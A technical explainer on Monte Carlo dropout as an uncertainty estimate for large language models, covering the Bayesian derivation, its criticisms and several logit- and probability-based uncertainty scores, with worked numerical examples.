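# Monte Carlo dropout as an estimate of model uncertainty in large language models

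## Dropout, logits and two kinds of uncertainty

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about its output. It runs the same input through the network several times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of something the network has not learned. Gal and Ghahramani proposed it in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016) for networks that classify images or predict quantities. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, which sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements as fluent as true ones. If the uncertainty score were high for the false statements, users could use it to decide which answers to check.

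### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

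probability of token i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)), where V is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Perth. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a difference of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable, so a fairly modest gap between logits is enough to push a probability to nearly 1.

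The simplest uncertainty score, here 29.5%, is one minus the highest probability from this single pass. This is the softmax baseline, and any method that needs more computation has to outperform it. Longer answers are harder to score because each token has its own distribution, so a twenty-token answer has twenty. A classifier produces only one distribution, over a fixed set of labels. As Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a language model picks a token, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token.

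### Dropout in training

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, attributed part of the problem to units that learn to correct the errors of particular other units in ways that work only on the training set. Dropout makes it harder for units to rely on particular others by removing some at random. For each training example, it draws a new random mask that sets some units' activations to zero, and the training step uses only the remaining units. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ such "thinned" networks, all sharing the same weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with an ordinary penalty on large weights had a test error of 1.62%, while the same architecture with dropout added had an error of 1.25%.

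The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit is dropped. (Srivastava and colleagues, like Gal and Ghahramani in their formulas, write p for the probability that a unit stays, so their 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2.) Dropping units lowers the total signal that reaches the next layer, so implementations usually multiply the surviving activations by 1/(1−p) to compensate. With p = 0.2, an activation of 2.0 becomes 0 one time in five and 2.5 the other four times, so its average is still 2.0. Dropout therefore multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and variance p/(1−p). The amount of noise depends heavily on the rate, since this variance is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

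Dropout is normally off at inference, when the trained network is in use. The *Dropout* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, describes the layer then as an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Dropout is turned off partly because people usually want the same input to give the same output, and partly because the full network already gives a good approximation to the average over all 2ⁿ thinned networks, which nobody could compute directly.

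Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation by sampling. They classified MNIST digits by averaging the predictions of randomly thinned networks, and needed about 50 networks to match the error rate of a single pass through the full network. Larger samples did slightly better, but the gain was well within one standard deviation. Sampling therefore took much more computation for little improvement in accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani ran the same kind of repeated passes, but also measured how far the predictions spread around their average.

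### Two questions, two kinds of uncertainty

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a test set that includes the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Royalists and Parliamentarians are both correct answers. Even perfect knowledge of the history gives a model no reason to put all its probability on either one, and more training data would not change that. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data.

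The question "Who was the first stationmaster at this small rural station?" has exactly one right answer, but a model has not learned it if the training text never mentioned the name. A single added document could fix that. This is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right and could be reduced with more training data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives niche technical knowledge and events after the end of training as typical cases, and Kang and colleagues add the example of a model trained mostly on English and then used on a language with little written material.

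The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin flip. If nobody measures how the coin leaves the hand, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the best forecast is 50/50. Once someone measures it, physics determines the result, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because the forecaster has to learn the physics. Goloburda and colleagues treat a vague question as a separate source of uncertainty, since the remedy is to ask the user what they meant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation. The distinction still matters because the two kinds call for different actions. The system should look up the stationmaster's name or decline to answer, but it should simply answer the question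 about the Civil War.

### Why one softmax output is not enough

A model that has learned the Civil War thoroughly might give 50% to each faction. A model with no information about the stationmaster might give 50% to each of two plausible surnames, so the softmax baseline is 50% in both cases. Ignorance tends to flatten the output distribution, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes, but so does having several good answers. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of at most 1/N, and Goloburda and colleagues observe that probability-based scores then wrongly indicate a gap in knowledge.

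Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no function of a model's output distribution alone can recover its epistemic uncertainty. They define this uncertainty as the distance between the true distribution of answers and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when the two are identical). Whatever probabilities the model assigns to K possible answers, its epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is the same. But if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability, which can be at most 1/K, the uncertainty is at least log K. Any score computed from the model's distribution is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

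Gal and Ghahramani were more worried about a network that shows no hesitation than about one that visibly hesitates. They sketch a problem with two classes in which all the training data lie within a narrow band. The data determine the network's function inside the band, but outside it the function continues in whatever direction it was heading. At a point far from the data, the logit is therefore large and the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1, which nothing in the training data supports. Many other functions fit the data equally well but diverge outside the band, some rising and others falling. Suppose three of them give logits of 8, 1 and −6 for class 1 against class 2. The corresponding probabilities are 99.97%, 73% and 0.2%, and their average is 58%. Any one of these functions alone would not show this disagreement.

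The sketch is idealised, but real networks behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from ReLU units almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. ReLU units, which are very common, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through.

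### The procedure

What is missing, then, is a supply of alternative functions that all fit the training data. Training many networks from scratch would provide one, at great cost. MC dropout takes its alternatives from the thinned versions of a single network, on the argument that random masks approximate draws from the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. The steps are these:

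1. Take a trained network and switch its dropout layers back to their training behaviour. Leave the weights alone.
2. Run the input through with a freshly drawn mask and record the logits. This is one stochastic pass.
3. Repeat with the same input and new masks until there are T passes.
4. Apply the softmax to each set of logits and average the resulting probabilities. The average is the prediction.
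5. Measure how much the T passes differ from one another. That is the uncertainty score.

Suppose four passes on the Australian question give Canberra probabilities of 71%, 69%, 72% and 68%, while four passes with another network give 95%, 40%, 88% and 57%. Both sets average 70%, but only the second suggests that the answer depends on which units were present. Sampling several answers from a model without dropout would not reveal this, because the logits for a given text stay the same and only the random draw varies.

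Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration used LeNet, a small image network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They gave it twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated a little further than the one before, and ran 100 passes on each. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the first image, the ranges of the logits for the competing digits were well separated. On the images labelled 5, the ranges overlapped, and the softmax output could take almost any value between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask. The demonstration used a single digit chosen to illustrate the point, so it provides little evidence of how often the method catches errors.

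The method works the same way in a language model but produces many more numbers. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) records a logit for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text, on every pass. It also forces the dropout layers on, with a rate of 0.1 in the attention layers, because some models ship with dropout disabled. *UAT-LITE* (2026) varies the rate across the network, using 0.1 for the embeddings that represent the input tokens, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers. Whoever runs the method has to choose these rates, and the spread across passes depends on them.

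Step 1 also limits who can use the method. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classes MC dropout as a "white-box" technique, one that needs access to the inside of the model. People who reach a commercial model only through an interface cannot drop units, even when the interface returns token probabilities along with the text. In practice, only the model's developer and people who run a model with downloadable weights can use MC dropout.

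### Judging an uncertainty score

AUROC is the most common measure of whether a spread of logits is useful as an uncertainty score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

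Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to 100 answers and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 10 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the size of these gaps, weighted by group size. If the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, that group has no gap and the ECE is 2.5 points. Halving every confidence would make the calibration much worse but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Calibration applies to the averaged prediction from step 4, not to the logit variance, which is not a probability.

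Selective answering, in which the system answers when uncertainty is low and declines otherwise, comes closest to how someone would use an uncertainty score. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and declining the 30 most uncertain removes 13 of the errors, coverage falls to 70% and risk falls from 20% to 10%. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. Goloburda and colleagues summarize a similar curve as a prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for declining at random and 1 for declining in the ideal order.

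On that measure, all 16 methods they tried got worse when questions had several right answers. Averaged over five models, the score for the plain probability of the answer fell from 0.580 to 0.417. None of the 16 methods was MC dropout. Tomov and colleagues tested disagreement between networks, using three separately trained language models and a ranking score that reads like an AUROC. Disagreement scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia questions with a single answer, but only 0.50 to 0.51, or chance level, on a set of questions with several. They explain that if each network settles firmly on a different right answer, disagreement is at its maximum even though the average of their predictions may match the truth exactly.

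By contrast, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers with the least uncertainty by a model's own score, disagreement between models was still significantly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Both results concern separate models rather than dropout masks of one network, so they apply to MC dropout only by analogy. Still, they suggest that disagreement is most useful for catching confident mistakes and is hard to interpret when a question has more than one right answer.

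## Why random masks can stand for uncertainty about weights

Noise can make a network's output vary without indicating what the network has failed to learn. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the noise from dropout's random masks is different because training fits the weights to it. On their account, any network trained with dropout has already produced an approximation to the posterior over its weights.

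### The posterior and its stand-in

Write W for all the weights of a network, and X and Y for the training inputs and outputs. Bayesian inference starts from a prior P(W), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and updates it:

P(W | X, Y) = P(Y | X, W) × P(W) / P(Y | X)

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. Run the network, see how much probability it gives to the training outputs, and multiply by the prior. The denominator averages the first factor over every possible setting of the weights. With a million weights that is an integral in a million dimensions, which nobody can compute. Prediction runs into the same difficulty, because the forecast for a new input x* is an average over the posterior:

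P(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ P(y* | x*, W) P(W | X, Y) dW

Variational inference gets around this by choosing a family of simpler distributions q(W), finding the member closest to the posterior, and averaging over that instead. Gal and Ghahramani's family is an odd one. For each layer i, take an ordinary weight matrix M_i and multiply each column by its own random number z, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

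W_i = M_i × diag(z_1, z_2, …, z_K)

Column j holds the weights that multiply the activation of unit j in the layer below, so zeroing the column has the same effect as dropping the unit. A draw from q is a dropout mask. All that remains to fit is the matrices M_i, and these are the weights that a dropout network learns anyway. (The factor 1/(1−p) that implementations apply to surviving units can be folded into M_i.)

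### From the KL divergence to the dropout loss

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior. It contains the posterior, so nobody can evaluate it directly, but Bayes' rule shows that it differs only by a constant from

−∫ q(W) log P(Y | X, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ P(W))

Minimising this expression therefore minimises the divergence. The first term is the misfit to the training data, averaged over masks. The second term penalises moving q away from the prior.

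The first term is a sum of N terms, one for each training example, and each is an average over all masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average by running the example through the network with one randomly drawn mask and recording minus the log probability of the correct output. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, so the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. Dropout training computes the same estimate when it draws a new mask for every example.

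For the second term, they assume a Gaussian prior that gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A large l favours small weights and smooth functions. The penalty is then approximately (1−p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of each M_i, plus a similar term for the biases. Weight decay, a standard addition to the training loss, also penalises squared weights, with a user-set strength λ.

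Let τ be the precision of the data, meaning one divided by the variance of its noise. Dividing the whole expression by τN gives

(1/N) × Σ loss(example n, one mask) + Σ (1−p)l²/(2τN) × ‖M_i‖²

where ‖M_i‖² is the sum of squared entries. This is the ordinary dropout loss with λ = (1−p)l²/(2τN), so training that lowers one lowers the other. For classification the loss is the usual softmax loss and τ is 1. That case includes language models, which classify the next token.

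Gal and Ghahramani state the result for deep Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. They note in their appendix that the derivation can equally be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights. Later critics mostly read it that way.

### The predictive mean and variance

With q in place of the posterior, averaging over weights means averaging over masks. For a network that predicts a single number, let ŷ_t be the output of pass t. Then

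predictive mean ≈ (1/T) × Σ ŷ_t

predictive variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) × Σ ŷ_t² − (predictive mean)²

The last two terms of the variance are the sample variance across passes, which stands for epistemic uncertainty. The inverse precision 1/τ is the noise in the data, the aleatoric part, and here it is the same for every input. Rearranging the formula for λ gives its size:

τ = (1−p)l² / (2Nλ)

Suppose four passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0, from a network with p = 0.1, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001. The sample variance is 0.08. The precision is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the noise term is 1/4.5, or about 0.22. The predictive variance is therefore 0.30, and most of it comes from the noise term, which does not depend on the sampled masks.

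Gal and Ghahramani used the identity in the other direction, to calculate the weight decay from τ and l. They chose the τ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data and set l to 0.01 for most datasets. On each of ten standard regression datasets, small networks treated this way had a better average test log-likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods. Log-likelihood is higher when a forecast is both close to the truth and suitably wide. Dropout needed about ten times as many training iterations to converge. The test also covers the whole forecast, including 1/τ, so it does not isolate the spread across masks.

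Their best-known illustration uses about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, at dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and used them to extrapolate the curve. No model reproduced the seasonal cycle. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted a value of 0 (on the normalised scale) with high confidence, which was plainly wrong. MC dropout on the same network also predicted poorly, but the spread across passes widened, much as the uncertainty did for a Gaussian process fitted for comparison. They used 1,000 passes for the plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

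The spread kept growing with distance for ReLU units but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this difference to the two types of unit corresponding to different Gaussian processes.

### The assumptions, checked against a transformer

The argument covers networks trained with dropout, but many large language models are trained without it (a later section covers this case). Their weights were not fitted to random masks, so the match between the two losses doesn't apply to them. Changing the dropout rate after training causes a milder version of the same problem. Training at a rate of 0.1 fits the matrices M_i for masks drawn at that rate, while masks drawn at 0.3 come from a different q that was not fitted.

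The derivation also puts dropout before every weight layer. According to the appendix, omitting it before some layers amounts to mixing Bayesian estimates with point estimates, which treat those layers' weights as known. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, place dropout differently. The original 2017 design applies dropout to the embeddings and to each block's output, just before adding that output to the running total. Many implementations also drop attention weights, the numbers that set how much one token draws on another. The network computes these anew for each text, so they are not parameters, and masking them does not correspond to a draw from a distribution over parameters.

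Standard dropout layers cause a further mismatch by drawing a separate mask at every token position. A transformer uses the same weight matrices at every position, so a Bayesian draw would fix one set of weights for the whole text. With separate masks, the whole forward pass does not correspond to any single set of weights. Reusing one mask across positions would remove this mismatch.

Weight decay fits the derivation least well. With τ = 1, the identity gives a prior variance of 1/l² = (1−p)/(2Nλ). For a model trained on a trillion tokens, with each token counted as an example, p = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the implied prior has a standard deviation of about 0.000007. Nobody would choose a prior so concentrated around zero, and the weights of trained models are far larger. Popular optimisers also apply weight decay separately from the loss, so the identity fits even less well. For most language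 models, then, the derivation motivates MC dropout, but the case for using it has to rest on measurements.

### What dropout does to a single unit

The derivation does not show how large the spread will be or what makes it large. A single linear unit does. Its output is the sum of weights times activations, w_i × a_i, and dropout multiplies each term by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance p/(1−p). Variances of independent terms add, so

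variance = p/(1−p) × Σ (w_i × a_i)²

A unit with weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 and input activations of 1, 2 and 2 has products of 0.5, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5.25. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance of its output is 5.25 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.58. The output has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.76, so its sign is quite uncertain. The middle input accounts for 76% of the variance. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the output's variance would be 5.25.

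The formula shows that MC dropout directly measures how heavily an output depends on a few large contributions. If a single unit contributes 2, the variance at a dropout rate of 0.1 is 0.44. If ten units contribute 0.2 each, the output is the same but the variance is 0.044.

Training makes this relevant to uncertainty. When the loss is the squared error, its average over masks is

(correct value − average output)² + variance across masks

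Dropout training thus pushes down the variance at the training inputs, by spreading the computation over many units or by shrinking weights, but nothing pushes it down at other inputs. Gal (2016) derives this variance term explicitly for linear regression in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of the thesis that followed the original paper. This effect is probably the best reason to expect a smaller spread on familiar inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the Bayesian interpretation, though it does require that the model was trained with dropout.

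The formula also gives a simpler explanation of the Mauna Loa curves. Far from the data, ReLU activations grow in proportion to distance, so the variance, which depends on their squares, grows without limit. Tanh activations level off, and so does the variance. On this reading, the widening partly reflects the size of the activations rather than the absence of data. According to the appendix, the dropout model is also not calibrated, and its uncertainty can increase with the magnitude of the data. Transformers rescale activations inside every block, so unfamiliar text should not widen the spread merely by producing larger activations.

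### More data need not shrink the spread

The variance formula does not include the number of training examples. This is a serious gap, because epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Ian Osband of DeepMind raised this objection in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a network is trained with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed regulariser, then retrained with every example in the dataset repeated a thousand times, the average loss is the same function as before. Its minimum is therefore the same, and so is the network's distribution over outputs. The paper was concerned with agents that learn by trial and error, which need to recognise when they have tried an action often enough.

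They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and one could reply that copies contain no new information. But the model in the derivation treats every example as an independent observation, so its exact posterior would narrow. Fresh data lead to the same trouble. *Deep Insights* works out both the exact posterior and the dropout solution for linear regression, and the smallest case is enough to compare them. Let the input always be 1, the noise and prior variances both be 1, the outputs average 2 and the dropout rate be 0.1:

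| Training examples | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The exact variance falls by a factor of ten, while the dropout variance rises slightly. It rises because more data weaken the prior's pull towards zero, so the weight grows, and a larger weight has more spread under dropout. The objection therefore holds even when weight decay is rescaled with N, as the derivation requires. If λ stays fixed instead, the problem is worse. Under the identity, duplicating the dataset doubles N, which halves τ and therefore doubles the supposed noise variance in the data.

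Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the diagnosis. With a fixed rate, they note, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. Their remedy is to learn the rate. For a layer with K inputs, the KL penalty contains a term that ordinary training can ignore because it does not depend on the weights:

−(K/N) × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

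H is the entropy of a single keep-or-drop choice and is largest at p = 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. As N grows, this pull weakens and the misfit term, which is usually smaller with less noise, dominates. *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that, barring degenerate inputs, the best rate approaches zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

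Gradient descent cannot adjust the dropout rate p through masks of 0s and 1s, because a given mask does not change smoothly with p. Gal and colleagues replaced these masks with values between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0 or 1, drawn from the Concrete distribution, which varies smoothly with p. They tested the method on points scattered around the line y = 2x + 8, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned dropout rates dropped from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4.

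The dropout rates fell with more data, as they should, but slowly. As the data grew a thousandfold, p/(1−p), the noise on each unit, fell from about 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, whereas the exact posterior variance for a straight line would shrink by a factor of roughly a thousand. Shrinking or more evenly spread weights may have made up some of the difference. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a learned rate eventually improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

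Learning the dropout rate can also go wrong. In one set of experiments in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the variational objective but gave worse predictions on held-out data. This happened at one setting of the precision τ but not at two others. Gal suggests that the objective may be too loose a bound to choose the rate reliably, or that the rate may be part of the model itself, so that changing it means fitting a different model.

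In a language model with K in the thousands and N in the trillions, the entropy term nearly vanishes, so a dropout rate learned during pretraining would probably end up close to zero. The spread would then also be close to zero, even for facts that appear in the training text once or not at all. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples is much closer to the conditions in which Gal and colleagues tested their method.

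### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Whatever its overall size, the spread of predictions may fail to grow where the model should be less certain. One such place is the gap between two clusters of training data, where many different curves fit equally well. In "On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks" (2020), Andrew Foong and colleagues proved that MC dropout cannot show greater uncertainty in such a gap when the model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

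The variance formula shows why. Each hidden activation is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, or the reverse. Its square is therefore convex in the input, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance is convex too. If it is 0.1 at one cluster and 0.2 at the other, it can be at most 0.15 halfway between them, however wide the gap. Foong and colleagues also proved that deeper networks can in principle represent larger uncertainty in the gap, but similar failures persisted after training in their experiments.

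Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same with two hidden layers. They sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, left out the middle of the range, and compared MC dropout at a rate of 0.15 with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network fitted by a sampling method that needs much more computation. The uncertainty of both comparison models increased inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout spread stayed about the same everywhere, and in some places was narrower than over the training data. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside an unsampled region, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

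Pooling the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starting points did widen the uncertainty in the gap. That suggests that the alternative functions exist but that masking a single trained network does not produce them. The experiments used small networks and a fixed dropout rate applied only to the hidden layers, and Djupskås and colleagues want further tests before anyone rejects the method. A language model has dozens of layers and no simple equivalent of a gap on a line, so the result is only a reason to test the scores on unfamiliar text. A later section covers such tests.

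### Whether the approximation is Bayesian at all

Some objections concern the mathematics of the derivation more than the behaviour of the spread. The KL divergence between q and the prior is only defined if q gives zero probability to every set of weights that has zero probability under the prior. A Gaussian prior, being continuous, gives zero probability to any single point, while q puts all its probability on single points, one for each mask. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, point out that the divergence, which is central to the argument, is therefore undefined. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original paper.

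The original derivation avoids the problem by blurring each point into a very narrow Gaussian. The penalty then includes a constant that grows without limit as the blur shrinks, but the constant does not depend on the weights being trained. *Deep Insights* instead replaces the continuous prior with one defined on the finite set of numbers a computer can represent. Hron and colleagues proved that, once the growing constant is subtracted, both methods lead to the same limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of the objective that Gal and Ghahramani used, so the training procedure need not change. Unlike the usual objective, however, it does not give a lower bound on the probability of the data, which may explain why people have had to tune the prior's settings by trial and error. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation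 to the posterior.

The Bayesian justification is weaker for Gaussian dropout, a related method that multiplies activations by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off. Its usual derivation relies on a prior proportional to 1/|w|. That prior has infinite total probability, and Hron and colleagues show that the posterior generally does too, so q has no proper posterior to approximate. They conclude that the method may still work well as a form of penalised training, but that its uncertainty estimates do not have their usual meaning.

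In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude that it is not. They fitted a curve using a model with ten adjustable components, whose exact posterior is known. Ten components allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, and none of the resulting curves was the true one, so MC dropout gave the true curve zero probability. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

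This test is arguably too strict. Any finite collection of networks fails it, including a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately), because no member will match the truth exactly. A user needs the spread of predictions to have about the right width, which is possible even with a distribution made of separate points.

Le Folgoc and colleagues' objection about where the points lie is harder to answer. Training chooses a single set of weights, and every other point is that set with some entries replaced by zero. The dropout distribution always has this pattern, while the posterior may have one peak or several, in any position. The best available defence is a calculation in *Deep Insights* that starts from a different prior, which sets whole groups of weights to zero with some probability. Under the approximately optimal q, each group is then also either exactly zero or near a learned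 value, which resembles dropout. But in that calculation the data determine how often each group is zero, whereas ordinary dropout uses a rate the user picks.

Le Folgoc and colleagues also object that the user chooses the dropout rate, often by looking at accuracy. The choice matters because a rate of 0 reduces MC dropout to a single point estimate, while a rate of 1 sets every weight to zero. They suggest reading dropout as a change to the model that adds a prior favouring sparse networks. The masks are drawn from that prior and never updated by the data. Concrete Dropout partly addresses the objection by fitting the rate to the data, but it fits only one rate per layer, so every unit in a layer is equally likely to drop out regardless of how tightly the data constrain its weights.

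## From repeated passes to logit variance and other scores

Each stochastic pass returns a full set of logits, and anyone who wants to rank answers by uncertainty has to reduce T such sets to one number. There are several ways to do this, and two of them can put the same pair of inputs in opposite orders. The formulas here apply to a single prediction, meaning a class label or the next token at one position. (The next section deals with scores for whole sequences.)

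### Mean, variance and covariance of the logits

Write z_t,i for the logit of token i on pass t. Its mean and sample variance are

mean logit: z̄_i = (1/T) × Σ_t z_t,i

logit variance: s_i² = (1/(T−1)) × Σ_t (z_t,i − z̄_i)²

The divisor is T−1 because deviations from a sample's own mean come out slightly too small. The covariance matrix S extends the second formula to pairs of tokens:

S_ij = (1/(T−1)) × Σ_t (z_t,i − z̄_i)(z_t,j − z̄_j)

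The diagonal of S holds the variances. The off-diagonal entry S_ij is positive if logits i and j tend to rise and fall together. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, S has 2.5 billion entries, but there is no need to build it because the T recorded sets of logits contain the same information.

The covariances matter because the softmax responds only to differences between logits. The variance of the gap between tokens i and j is

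S_ii + S_jj − 2 × S_ij

The variance of the gap between two logits depends on their covariance as well as their individual variances. If both logits have a variance of 1, the gap has a variance of 0.2 when their covariance is 0.9, and 3.8 when it is −0.9.

### Movement that changes no probability

Suppose three passes on the Australian question give Canberra, Sydney and Perth logits of (3, 2, 0), (8, 7, 5) and (−2, −3, −5). Every pass gives Canberra a probability of 70.5%, because the passes differ only by a constant added to all three logits. Each city's logit still has a sample variance of 25 across the passes. Raw logit variance therefore counts this shared shift as uncertainty, although it has no effect on the prediction.

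Ordinary training does not constrain the common level of the logits. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, shows that the slope of the training loss is exactly zero in the direction that shifts all logits equally. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, explain where the level comes from in a language model. Each logit is the dot product of a token's output embedding (a learned vector) with the final hidden state, so the mean logit is the dot product of the mean embedding with that state. The mean embedding is usually some way from zero, which they attribute to the Adam optimiser. A dropout mask that shifts the hidden state along the mean embedding will therefore move all the logits together. In their small models, the mean logit moved far from zero at high learning rates unless they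 used a method to control it.

One remedy is to centre the logits on each pass by subtracting their average over the vocabulary from each one. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, also constrain the logits to sum to zero when they convert a distribution over logits into one over probabilities. Without this constraint, many different sets of logits would correspond to the same probabilities.

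Centring has a drawback with large vocabularies, because the average gives every token equal weight. Suppose a mask lowers the logits of 50,000 improbable tokens from −20 to −22 and leaves the logits of Canberra and Sydney unchanged. The probabilities barely change, but the centred logits of both cities rise by almost 2.

Log-probabilities avoid this. The log-probability of token i is

log p_i = z_i − log(Σ_j exp(z_j))

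and likely tokens dominate the subtracted term. The trouble here is that a token with a probability near 1 has a log-probability near 0, which is as high as it can go, so its variance is tiny however much the logits move.

The third option is the variance of the gap between the top two logits. The two tokens should be the top two in the averaged prediction and should stay the same for all T passes. If each pass used its own top two, the gap could never be negative, and the score would not reflect changes in which token ranks first. Gap variance ignores every other token, which is harmless for a classifier with two classes but can matter for a language model. For example, if the top two tokens begin two spellings of the same name, their gap has little to do with whether the answer is right.

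With two classes, the variance of the gap between the logits and the variance of the centred logits rank inputs in the same order. If the gap is d, the centred logits are d/2 and −d/2, so each has a quarter of the gap's variance. The variance of the log-probabilities can give a different ranking.

### Scores computed from probabilities

The other common scores apply the softmax on each pass first. Let p_t,c be the probability of class c on pass t, and p̄_c its average over the passes. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, use three scores on text classification and on the task of finding names in text:

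sampled maximum probability = 1 − max_c p̄_c

probability variance = (1/C) × Σ_c (1/T) × Σ_t (p_t,c − p̄_c)²

mutual information (BALD) = H(p̄) − (1/T) × Σ_t H(p_t)

Here C is the number of classes and H is the entropy, −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and log C when all classes are equally likely. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction, can also be used as a score by itself.

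Two cases show what each score measures. On the question about the English Civil War, suppose every pass gives 50% to each faction. The entropy of the average is log 2, or 0.693 nats, and each pass has the same entropy, so the mutual information is zero. The probability variance is also zero. On the question about the stationmaster, suppose half the passes give 100% to one surname and the other half give 100% to another. The entropy of the average is again 0.693, but each pass has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is also 0.693.

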